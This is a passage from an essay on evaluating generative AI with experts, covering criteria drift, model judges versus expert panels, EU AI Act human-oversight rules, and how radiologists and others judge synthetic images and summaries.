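In a separate test without these participants, the researchers compared EvalGen with a fully automatic system that chose its own criteria. For descriptions of Amazon products, four checks based on criteria the researchers picked caught 73 percent of the bad outputs, while the automatic system's nine checks caught 49 percent. Each set also rejected 39 percent of the good outputs. On transcripts of doctor-patient calls, having the researchers choose the criteria made no difference to accuracy, and each set caught only a third of the bad outputs.

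The participants were software developers looking at tweets, whereas physicians already have professional standards for a good summary, so the study does not show that physicians' standards would drift as much. Gren and Dobslaw (2026) describe something similar among domain experts in *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, though they draw on their own experience with companies and give no measurements. They report that a system typically needs three to five rounds of revision before it satisfies the experts. Early rounds turn up missing sources of information, and later ones concern tone, caveats and unusual cases.

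However, people who revise their criteria after seeing a model's outputs may just be fitting the criteria to those outputs. Two of Shankar and colleagues' participants first required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often it failed, they required only that most items be. Outputs that would have failed now passed, though the model had not improved. Similarly, physicians who read 50 summaries that never mention whether the patient lives alone might come to feel that a summary needn't mention it.

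This objection is serious, but it doesn't apply to every change of mind. Suppose a physician reads a summary that gives a drug's dose but not the date it was prescribed, and she then requires summaries to date every dose. The summary prompted the new requirement, but her reason for it is medical, and she could defend it to a colleague who had never seen the model. The requirement also makes the test harder for the model to pass, whereas a change that excuses a common fault deserves more suspicion.

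The hospital can guard against fitted criteria by splitting the summaries into two batches. Its physicians would revise their criteria freely on the first batch, then apply them unchanged to the second, and only the second would count towards the model's score. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle fully, and compare graders to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they meet new mistakes. If the second batch has a new kind of fault, the physicians should report it separately and add it to the criteria for the next trial. They would have to repeat some of this work whenever the vendor changed the model.

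### Errors that specialists notice

Neither of these arguments gives much reason for the inspector to have specialist training. The case for that starts from the premise that people outside the field can't recognize some errors. If some of those errors are serious, a hospital that relied on laypeople or engineers to inspect summaries would miss them.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) studies how scientists judge a model's answers to questions about scientific papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers on aircraft noise and testing materials without damaging them. A search program picked out relevant sentences from the papers, and Mixtral, a small open model, then answered the questions. The scientists and a language-model developer labelled what they noticed in the answers.

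The developer and the scientists produced 49 different labels, of which 20 were shared, 15 came only from the scientists, and 14 came only from the developer. One answer described the tests of a set of microphones but left out the main early test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. The developer noted that important information was missing, while the scientist identified the missing test and where it belonged in the sequence.

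From these labels the team built a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories, such as incomplete answers and failures to combine several papers. They then asked ten more scientists and engineers to read answers about their own papers, first without guidance and then with a 34-question checklist based on the schema. Before using the checklist, all ten found places where the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight found that it had missed a main point. When one asked what a diffractive optic is, the model replied that it works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, which sounds knowledgeable but leaves out diffraction.

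The same experts were poor at catching false citations. Only one of the ten reported any while reading freely. With the checklist, eight did according to the paper's summary table, although its text names only five. Looking up a citation takes patience but no knowledge of optics, and the experts found the checklist tiring.

This is decent evidence that specialists see things others miss, though it rests on a comparison with one developer. The scientists were also judging answers about papers they had written themselves. A physician reading a stranger's record has medical expertise but doesn't know the patient, so she is less likely to notice what is missing. The developer also used 14 labels that the scientists did not, which suggests that inspection shouldn't be left to specialists alone.

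### Model judges and expert panels

Experts also disagree. Gren and Dobslaw report that senior experts in the same organisation often interpret its policies differently, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that some scientists wanted technical detail that others dismissed as wordy. A hospital might therefore prefer a model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs against set criteria. It costs far less than a physician and could grade every summary overnight. If it also agrees with experts as closely as they agree with each other, the case for paying experts to grade looks weak.

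Two recent comparisons suggest that a model can judge outputs in place of experts. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts and several model judges marked answers to 101 tasks against lists of criteria. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and a model judge chose the better of two AI-written research reports, with five experts for each of ten pairs.

| Comparison | Measure of agreement | Expert with expert | Model with expert |
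|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Cohen's kappa (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.589 | 0.535 to 0.605, depending on the model |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Share of matching choices | 58% | 68% |

The larger gap, in *The Alien Space of Science*, rests on only 50 human judgements, and the uncertainty range around the paper's 68 percent is 54 to 80 percent. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used a jury of three models to score diagnoses of patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, and found the jury stable and reliable in all their tests. But they had calibrated its scores against specialist panels' scores, so the result is weak evidence for the reliability of a jury that no expert has calibrated.

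A model judge can also agree with experts more than they agree with each other without knowing more than they do. Suppose each expert independently prefers the better report 70 percent of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). A judge that always chose the better report would agree with each expert 70 percent of the time. These figures are close to those in *The Alien Space of Science*, where the judge matched the majority of experts on eight pairs out of ten. But on a pair where most experts were wrong, a judge that always reproduced their most common mistake would score just as well. The figures show that the judge is less erratic than a single expert, which is useful, but a panel of experts would have the same advantage.

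Model judges are also not always consistent. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), several open models judged whether passages from 30 legal documents were enough to explain a court's decision. They reached only fair agreement with a legal expert at best, and often disagreed about the same document, while the expert's judgements were stable. Consistent judges can also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judge models gave nearly the same scores every time, but their scores correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. It also notes that model judges tend to favour text they generated.

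Both the number and the direction of a judge's errors matter to the hospital. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with two clinicians on 50 answers to medical questions that left out needed information. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician about whether an answer expressed enough uncertainty. Adding more judges of the same kind would not correct a leniency they share.

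Disagreement among experts can be informative. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded essays for the Thai bar exam. They broadly agreed on 12 of 15 grading decisions and split two to one on the other three. The 26 model judges agreed with them on the 12 but did not split the same way on the three. A hospital that used only the models' scores might never learn that its specialists were divided. If cardiologists and emergency physicians disagree about what a summary must contain, the hospital may need two kinds of summary, and averaging the grades would hide this.

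Model judges also depend on experts more than the price comparison suggests. In Johannesburg, the jury graded each diagnosis against a reference that specialists had supplied, and the judges in *PRBench* checked answers against criteria that experts had written. With that work done, a model can probably do much of the grading. But it cannot be relied on to report faults that the criteria leave out, so experts still need to read some summaries. Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose that programs check citations and notation, and that experts look for false technical claims and missed main points. They add that model judges may also miss invented citations, so a program that looks up each reference in a library catalogue seems safer.

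### Someone to answer for the decision

Even a perfect model judge would not settle who is responsible when a patient is harmed. Courts and hospitals cannot punish or discipline a model, so a person has to be answerable for decisions about treatment. Holding someone answerable is fair only if they could understand the output and refuse to follow it, and for a medical summary that requires medical training. On this argument, an expert should stay in the loop however accurate the model becomes.

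European law contains a version of this idea. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, a group that includes certain systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. A hospital's summariser would fall under it only if it belonged to this group, for example as a medical device that needs outside certification. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text. Providers, the companies that supply such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the overseers to:

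- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on outputs
- interpret the outputs correctly
- disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

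Article 14 does not apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to start in August 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

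Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias, and an overseer who is aware of it can still accept a wrong summary at the end of a long shift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but only the hospital can give a physician more time per patient. Article 14 also describes the bias only as over-reliance, so it does not cover a physician who rejects every sound summary, which would not help her patients either.

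In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green objects to rules of this kind in general. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they assume abilities people lack. Research suggests that people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and often make the results worse when they override it. Green also argues that human oversight gives a false sense of security, which leads agencies to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to reject. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

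Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official who receives a risk score cannot look up the right answer, while a physician can check a summary against the record. The physician may therefore do better than the people in those studies, but the hospital shouldn't assume so. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable for summaries too.

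Regulators have not yet settled what would count as such evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the summariser has a stop button and a warning about automation bias, but finding out whether physicians notice a missing allergy would take an experiment, for instance one with planted errors. The technical standards meant to spell out the Act's requirements are also late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

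Madeleine Clare Elish's objection is that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. One of its cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent the command to close a valve, but the valve was stuck open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who had relied on the panel.

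The hospital physician could end up in the same position. She didn't choose the model or decide how many patients she has to see, and if a summary omits an allergy, she is the last person who could have caught it. Calling her the overseer would allow the patient's family to sue her, but it wouldn't make the omission less likely.

Green's and Elish's objections are most damaging together. If physicians catch few errors, holding them responsible for all errors punishes them for lacking an ability the hospital never tested. The argument from responsibility shows only that somebody must be answerable, which could be the hospital that bought the model or the vendor that sold it. It is fair to hold a physician responsible for a summary if she had the record open, enough time to consult it and the authority to ignore the model, and if tests have shown that physicians in her position usually find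 the kind of error she missed.

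## What can an expert learn from looking at samples?

Whether physicians usually find a kind of error depends partly on whether it is visible in the outputs. Researchers have studied this longest with image generators, because a person can look through a hundred images in a few minutes.

Suppose a hospital's radiologists want a model that generates chest X-rays for students to practise on. The X-rays have to look real, which researchers call realism or fidelity. They should also show the range of bodies and diseases that real patients have, which is called coverage. None of them should copy a patient's X-ray from the training data, a fault known as memorisation. A radiologist who looks through a few hundred samples can judge realism fairly well, but she needs help judging coverage and memorisation.

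### Realism

For most pictures, realism means looking real to people, so people are the natural judges of it. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, used human judgements to check the automatic scores researchers then relied on. They tested 41 models, each trained on one of four image collections: small pictures of animals and vehicles, photographs of a thousand kinds of object, faces, and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers. Participants saw one image at a time, either generated or from the training set, and said whether it was real or fake. A model's human error rate is the share of images that participants got wrong, so a higher rate means the model produces more realistic images.

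The most popular automatic score was the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID. To compute it, a program passes 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and records a list of 2,048 numbers for each image. It then compares the two clouds of numbers:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the averages of the real and generated clouds, and Σ_r and Σ_g describe how each cloud spreads. The first term grows as the averages differ more, and the second as the spreads differ more. A lower score is better. Because the formula adds both terms into one number, an expert cannot tell from a poor score whether the images look wrong or are too much alike.

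Stein and colleagues found that no existing score correlated strongly with the human error rate, except on the small pictures of animals and vehicles. Participants found diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, the most realistic on three of the four collections. Yet these models often had worse FIDs than generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Inception-V3 caused much of this disagreement. When it processed photographs of faces, the parts of the image that most affected the score were usually outside the face. Replacing it with DINOv2, a network trained on a large and varied set of images without category labels, removed most of the disagreement between the scores and human judgments.

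If participants tended to mistake unusual real images for fakes, their judgements would have penalised models with more varied output. Stein and colleagues checked whether people misjudged rarer real images more often, and found no sign that they did.

Researchers have since changed the scores they use. *Scaling Generative Foundation Models for Chest Radiography with Rectified Flow Transformers* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an X-ray generator, RadiT, with Fréchet distances based on newer networks, including one trained on chest X-rays, and reports separate scores for realism and coverage. But the scores still depend on which real X-rays the generated ones are compared with. The largest version of RadiT had a coverage of 0.64 against a public benchmark and 0.92 against the researchers' own test set, although many of the X-rays in both came from the same source.

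### A model that only stores images

A program could store 100,000 real chest X-rays and return one at random whenever someone asks for a sample. Every sample would look real because it is a real X-ray, but the program could not generate a new one. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) use a similar lookup table in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* to show that a poor model of the data can produce convincing samples.

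The lookup table is a poor model because it assigns zero probability to any X-ray it has not stored, including the next patient's. Researchers commonly measure a model's fit by its average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to each image kept out of the training data. Theis and colleagues also describe a version of the table that adds noise too faint to see to each stored image. This version gives new X-rays a probability only slightly above zero, yet its samples look as good as before.

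The reverse can happen too. Suppose a model draws from an excellent distribution p one time in a hundred and otherwise produces noise from a distribution q. For any image x,

log[0.01p(x) + 0.99q(x)] ≥ log p(x) − log 100

The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61. Even for images of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands, so a loss of 4.61 leaves the mixture almost as good as p by this measure. But anyone who looked at ten samples from the mixture would probably see only noise.

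Inspecting samples and computing the log-likelihood therefore each reveal a failure that the other misses. Real models, and not just lookup tables, can gain realism while losing coverage. Stein and colleagues compared two versions of an image model called DiT. One used strong guidance, a setting that pushes the model towards typical examples of the requested category. People found its images harder to tell from real ones, although they varied less within each category.

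In practice, people look at few samples, perhaps too few for a radiologist to notice a lack of variety. Assogba, Pearce and Elliott (2023), in *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs*, interviewed four people at one technology company who trained and evaluated image models. These models often produced hundreds of thousands of images. One interviewee looked at about 64 at each step of an evaluation and never more than 100. Another looked at about 50 with colleagues, because a group found it hard to agree on more, and at least 200 when working alone.

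An expert who drew 200 samples from the table of 100,000 X-rays would have only an 18 percent chance of getting any X-ray twice, and she would still have to spot the repeat. Omissions are no easier to detect, because a condition that 1 percent of patients have would be missing from 200 samples 13 percent of the time even if the model reproduced it at the right rate.

Assogba and colleagues built Ravel, a tool that sorts up to 120,000 images into groups that look alike and displays real and generated images side by side, so that a person can find the groups with many real images and few or poor generated ones. Five people who had worked with generative models tried it for an hour each. Four of them noticed that a model of faces generated face paint poorly. One participant, who had been on the team that trained the model, discovered that it could not produce people in a style of fuzzy winter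 hat that was fairly common in the training data. He could have looked at excellent generated faces for a long time without thinking of hats, just as a physician can read a good summary without thinking of the transplant assessment it leaves out.

Participants' findings about one category did not carry over to others. When Assogba and colleagues asked five people which of two models produced more varied sea urchins, all five chose the same one. It later turned out to be the model that more often produced near-identical images in other categories.

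### Looking for duplicates

A person can judge coverage better if a program first selects what she looks at. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) bases this selection on the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Likewise, if a model can produce only a limited number of images, a fairly small sample will probably contain a duplicate.

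The test has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of images from the model.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 or so pairs that are most alike.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any shows the same image twice.
4. Repeat with new samples to see how often a duplicate turns up.

A sample of 400 images contains 79,800 pairs, too many for anyone to compare by eye. Arora and Zhang's program narrows these to 20 pairs but is too crude to decide which are duplicates. For faces, it only compared the images pixel by pixel. A person can easily tell whether two portraits show the same face in the same pose.

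To see what a duplicate implies, suppose the model can produce N different images, all equally likely, and we draw M of them. The second image differs from the first with probability 1 − 1/N. If it does, the third differs from both with probability 1 − 2/N, and so on. The chance that all M are different is therefore

(1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − (M − 1)/N) ≈ e^(−M²/2N)

The approximation works when M is much smaller than N, because 1 − x is close to e^(−x) for small x and the numbers from 1 to M − 1 add up to about M²/2. If half of all samples of size M contain a duplicate, then e^(−M²/2N) = 1/2, which gives

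N = M² / (2 ln 2)

With M = 400, N is 160,000 divided by 1.386, or about 115,000. Arora and Zhang leave out the 1.386 and give 160,000.

Samples of about 400 faces from two GANs contained duplicates at least half the time. This suggests that the models could produce fewer distinct faces than the 200,000-plus celebrity photographs they were trained on. A third GAN needed samples of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which implies about 720,000 distinct faces. Another model, trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles, needed samples of 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars, which implies just 1,800 distinct cars. These models are old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the method works on any model whose images are sharp enough to compare.

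The calculation assumes that every image is equally likely. Suppose instead that a model produces one particular X-ray 10 percent of the time and otherwise draws evenly from many millions. In a sample of 17, that X-ray will appear at least twice slightly more than half the time. The formula would then estimate about 200 distinct images, when the model can produce millions. Unequal probabilities always make duplicates more common, which makes the estimate too low. We therefore can't tell from frequent duplicates alone whether a model can produce few images or overuses some of them.

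Arora and Zhang reply that a model which overuses a few images has also failed to learn the distribution. That seems right for the hospital's purposes, since students would not benefit from seeing the same X-ray in every tenth case.

A lack of duplicates is much weaker evidence of good coverage, because the program might have missed matching pairs, and even a correct count of distinct images does not show what they contain. For example, a model could produce ten million different chest X-rays, none of which shows a collapsed lung. The test can therefore support a claim that coverage is poor, but to support a claim that it is good, someone has to compare the samples with real cases, as Ravel's users did.

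### Copies of the training data

A radiologist cannot recognise that a generated X-ray is a copy unless she has seen the original. If she judged realism alone, she would rate copies very highly. A program therefore has to find similar pairs of generated and training images before a person can decide whether one is a copy of the other.

Barr, Karmur and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs*, checked whether a model trained on 4,963 neck X-rays had reproduced any of them. Memorisation is a particular worry with a training set this small. Their program ranked pairs of real and synthetic X-rays by similarity, and two of the researchers examined the top 100 pairs for near-identical outlines of the vertebrae, soft tissue or flaws from the original scan. They found no copies but acknowledge that this does not rule out memorisation.

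One reason is that the program may not rank the right pair first. Theis and colleagues shifted small photographs slightly and searched for the closest training image by comparing pixels. A shift of only two pixels, which a person would barely notice, could make the program return a different photograph. Barr and colleagues compared a neural network's descriptions of the images instead of raw pixels, which should make the search less sensitive to such shifts. Still, a model might copy the unusual shape of one patient's vertebra into an otherwise new image, and a search over whole images could easily miss it.

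Automatic scores for memorisation have done worse. Stein and colleagues tested three and judged none of them reliable. For two of them, they replaced the training images with test images that the models had never seen and so could not have memorised. The scores hardly changed, so they were mostly measuring something other than memorisation. They recommend searching for copies directly, although this is laborious. Their search found exact copies from most of the models trained on the small pictures of animals and vehicles, but no conclusive evidence of exact copies from models trained on the three larger collections. Fewer than 0.5 percent of one model's images closely reproduced the content of a training photograph without matching its pixels.

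### Can radiologists tell synthetic X-rays from real ones?

Realism is harder to judge in X-rays than in photographs of bedrooms, because most people would accept an X-ray with impossible anatomy. Several groups have therefore asked specialists to tell real X-rays from synthetic ones. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) first had radiologists diagnose 60 chest X-rays without telling them that half were synthetic. About ten days later, they asked the radiologists which ones were synthetic. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025) showed readers a real and a synthetic chest X-ray side by side and let them answer that they could not decide. Barr and colleagues put one real neck X-ray among three synthetic ones, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues mixed 50 real chest X-rays with 50 generated by RadiT.

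| Test | Readers | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, March 2025 | 16 radiologists | 86% of real and 74% of synthetic X-rays | 50% |
| Schuit and colleagues, August 2025 | 3 radiologists, 2 of them still in training | 50.4% of the pairs they decided | 50% |
| Barr and colleagues, October 2025 | 6 neuroradiologists and 2 spine surgeons | 29.0% of 400 trials | 25% |
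| De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, June 2026 | 3 lung specialists | Near chance | 50% |

In the table, specialists did much worse at spotting synthetic X-rays in August 2025 than in March. But half of the synthetic X-rays in the August test came from RoentGen, the diffusion model that produced all of those in March, and other differences between the tests could explain much of the gap.

Image size is probably one of them. Wong and colleagues showed X-rays of 512 by 512 pixels, whereas Schuit and colleagues used 256 by 256, as did Barr and colleagues. Radiologists normally work with images more than a thousand pixels on each side and can adjust the contrast. A small image hides fine detail in the lungs and blood vessels, where Wong's radiologists found some of the flaws.

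The readers also differed. In the August test, the two trainees sometimes took real X-rays for synthetic ones because they did not recognise a pacemaker, catheter or surgical clip. The three readers declined to decide on about two in five pairs. When they did decide, they did no better than chance on average, but they were right 80 percent of the time on X-rays that RoentGen had generated from the prompt "No lung opacity", mostly because they could see that the edge of the image cut off part of the lungs. When Wong and colleagues pooled the 16 radiologists' votes on each X-ray, the majority was right 96.7 percent of the time, so the radiologists must have made their mistakes largely on different images.

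In some of the tests, an expert had already removed the worst images. A radiologist screened RoentGen's output for Wong and colleagues, and Barr and colleagues discarded X-rays with implausible anatomy, such as a windpipe behind the spine. When they screened a larger set of 27,000 images the same way, they kept 20,063 and discarded about a quarter. The result of 29 percent describes only images that passed screening, so a hospital that let students use the unscreened model could not rely on that figure.

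RadiT may well be more realistic than its predecessors. It was trained on over a million X-rays, produced images of 512 by 512 pixels, and scored far better than earlier models on the standard benchmark. But the three readers were lung specialists who regularly read chest X-rays, not radiologists. Sixteen radiologists with larger images might still find differences. The near-chance result means that these readers could not tell these images from real ones under these conditions. The result would be the same if the model had copied its training data.

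### Plausible images that are wrong

A generated X-ray could teach students something false even if every radiologist took it for a real one. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose image model, as a source of medical images. Clinicians rated images on a scale from 1 (not clinically plausible) to 5 (plausible and indistinguishable from a real image).

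In one test, the researchers requested ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck for people with different body mass indexes. A specialist gave the images an average plausibility score of 4.00, then tried to pick the image of the person with the higher index in each of 50 pairs. The specialist chose correctly in 18 pairs, chose wrongly in 16 and made no choice in the other 16. The images looked like good ultrasounds, but there was little sign that they reflected the requested differences in body mass index. The specialist did somewhat better on age, choosing correctly in two thirds of the pairs that she or he felt able to judge.

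The Doppler ultrasound images had a different problem. A Doppler image combines a picture of the artery with a colour map of the blood flow and a graph of its speed, and in a real patient these depend on one another. For instance, blood speeds up where an artery narrows. Nano Banana could reproduce the look of each part, but the flow and speed did not always match the narrowing in the picture. The specialist still identified the intended severity from four options 65.3 percent of the time, and the average plausibility score was 3.47. Someone who knew only what each part normally looks like might have scored the images higher, because the fault was in how the parts fitted together.

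A specialist can catch such contradictions if she deliberately compares the parts. But in the body mass test, each image could be coherent and still show the wrong kind of patient. To catch this error, she needs to know what the model was asked for, and the image must contain enough information to check it.

Images that look fake can also be useful. One clinician distinguished Nano Banana's chest X-rays from real ones with 76 percent accuracy. Peng and colleagues used 300 of the synthetic images to develop a classifier for pneumonia and tested it on a public set of real X-rays. Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 percent for a classifier trained on the same number of real X-rays. The difference was not statistically significant. The study was too small to show that the two kinds of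 training data are equally good, but it does show that the synthetic X-rays contained real information about pneumonia.

Some visible flaws mattered a lot, though. Nano Banana's raw X-rays carried a watermark and often extended beyond the chest. On a second public set, the classifier trained on these raw images ranked 64.3 percent of such pairs correctly, compared with 79.2 percent after the researchers cropped the images. With the carotid ultrasounds, adding synthetic images to the real training data slightly improved a program's estimates of body mass index, even though the specialist could barely tell higher-index images from lower-index ones. Peng and colleagues do not know whether the program learned something real about body mass or relied on some other feature of the images.

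Experts can help improve generated images by saying exactly what is wrong with them. A specialist who rated 100 synthetic CT scans gave those without kidney stones an average of 4.92 and those with stones only 3.40, commenting that some of the stones were too round or looked artificial. Peng and colleagues gave Nano Banana the comments on ten poor scans as editing instructions, and the average rating of those scans rose from 3.10 to 4.30. The specialist could see that the stones looked better. To find out whether the edited scans were also better for training students or a classifier, the researchers would have to train students or a classifier on them and test the trainees or the classifier on real patients' scans.

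## Does interacting with a model teach people what it will do next?

A specialist who looks at a generated X-ray or summary sees what a model did once. Before relying on the model, she wants to know what it will do with the next patient. She can try to find out by experimenting with its input or settings. People learn from this under favourable conditions, but those conditions are rare with language models.

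### Sliders with a target

Experimenting works best when a model has only a few controls. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross and colleagues made a measurable task out of it. The model is a function g that converts a short list of numbers z into an output g(z), such as an image, and each number has its own slider. A program draws two such lists, z and z′, and shows the participant both outputs. She can move the sliders for z, while z′ stays hidden. She has solved the problem when

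d(g(z), g(z′)) ≤ ε

where d measures how far apart the two outputs are and ε is the tolerance. The screen displays the current distance throughout. For simple shapes and line graphs, the outputs had to match by 90 percent, and a participant who had tried for 30 seconds could move on.

To check that success reflects understanding of the sliders, Ross and colleagues compared a model they expected people to understand with one they did not. Both produced images like those in dSprites, a collection of small black-and-white pictures of shapes. The interpretable model had one slider each for shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The other was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into five numbers and rebuild it. Its sliders were entangled, meaning each one changed several features at once.

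Fifteen workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk solved 75 percent of the problems with the interpretable model and 15 percent with the entangled one. Another group, using line graphs, solved 83 percent with the interpretable model and 34 percent with the entangled one.

A static version of the task did not consistently favor either model. Participants saw an output next to sets of example outputs and guessed whether one hidden number was low, medium or high. For shapes, they were right 75 percent of the time with the interpretable model and 61 percent with the entangled one, but for line graphs the figures were 65 and 81 percent. People could answer by matching pictures, without working out what the number meant. Some questions about the interpretable model were also nearly impossible to answer, because a shape that has hardly turned looks the same as one that has turned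 almost a full circle.

Ten students thought aloud while doing the slider task on handwritten digits. With the most interpretable model, they gave the sliders names such as "thickness" and "rotation", often choosing the same names, and then used what they had learned. With the entangled model, they tended to give up on working out what the sliders meant and moved one at a time while watching the score.

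None of these participants needed expertise in anything the models produced. Success at the task also does not mean that a model is good. People could hardly steer the entangled model, yet it reproduced new images of shapes slightly more accurately than the interpretable one.

### From sliders to prompts

A language model has no small set of meaningful sliders. The physician exploring a summariser can change any word of a patient's record, and a change that matters in one record may not matter in another. Moving the penicillin allergy to the fortieth note might make the model omit the allergy from one patient's summary but not from another's. Running the model twice on the same record may also produce two different summaries. Because the physician has no target to match, she also has no score to show whether she is getting closer.

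She also chooses which cases to try, and they are not a random sample of her future patients. She will probably test what she thinks could go wrong, so she might never find a weakness with scanned records.

*generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that displays alternative continuations of a language model's text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Beam search keeps the few most likely sequences so far, extends each of them, and again keeps the most likely, producing a branching tree. Most interfaces show only one branch, but generAItor draws the tree and labels each branch with its probability. The user can edit a word, prune a branch, restart from any point, or compare the trees produced by slightly different prompts.

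Suppose a summariser has written "The patient's aortic stenosis is" and gives the next word a 50 percent probability of being "moderate" and a 45 percent probability of being "severe". The finished summary would say "moderate" without showing that "severe" was almost as likely. A physician who saw both probabilities would have a reason to open the cardiology note.

But the probability of a word doesn't measure how likely the statement is to be true. A model could divide its probability between "severe" and "high-grade", which looks like doubt about the patient but is only a choice of wording. It could also give 99 percent to a wrong word that appears in several old notes. And the tree may contain no branch that mentions the allergy, so a physician looking for omissions would still have to think of it herself. Spinner and colleagues tried the tool with GPT-2 and Bloom, both far behind current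 models. Their user study examined whether people could use the tool, so it doesn't show whether the tool makes them better at predicting errors.

### What people infer from one answer

Most people who try a language model have only its answers to go on. They ask a few questions and then decide what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function. It matters because people's expectations determine how they use the model:

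performance in use = Σ h(x) · t(x)

Here h(x) is the share of all uses that people devote to question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. A more capable model can therefore be right less often in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and people use it only for arithmetic, so it is right every time. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. If people conclude that it can do all three and use it equally for each, it is right only two thirds of the time.

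To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logical puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. This is often sensible, since knowing about a television comedy is little evidence of being able to do arithmetic. When people did generalise, they did so fairly predictably, and a wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change their minds. But the models did not always fail where a person would expect. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then got an almost identical problem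 wrong. People who had seen the correct answer had become more confident that the model would solve the second problem.

Vafa and colleagues then scored how well expectations would fit eight models. For each question, the score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α is the weight on mistakes. With α = 1, which suits someone who would use the model when a right answer is more likely than not, GPT-4 had the highest score. With α = 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99 percent sure, it had the lowest.

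The second ranking is weak evidence that people overestimate stronger models in particular, because the eight scaled scores ran only from 0.379 to 0.392. The confidence figures were also predictions from a program trained on the survey, each based on a single earlier answer. The level of the scores is more informative than their order. Because mistakes were weighted so heavily, the scores depend almost entirely on how confident people would have been in answers that turned out wrong, which is roughly 60 percent for every model. The figures describe models that are now old, but users still have to guess from a few answers where a model will fail.

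### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

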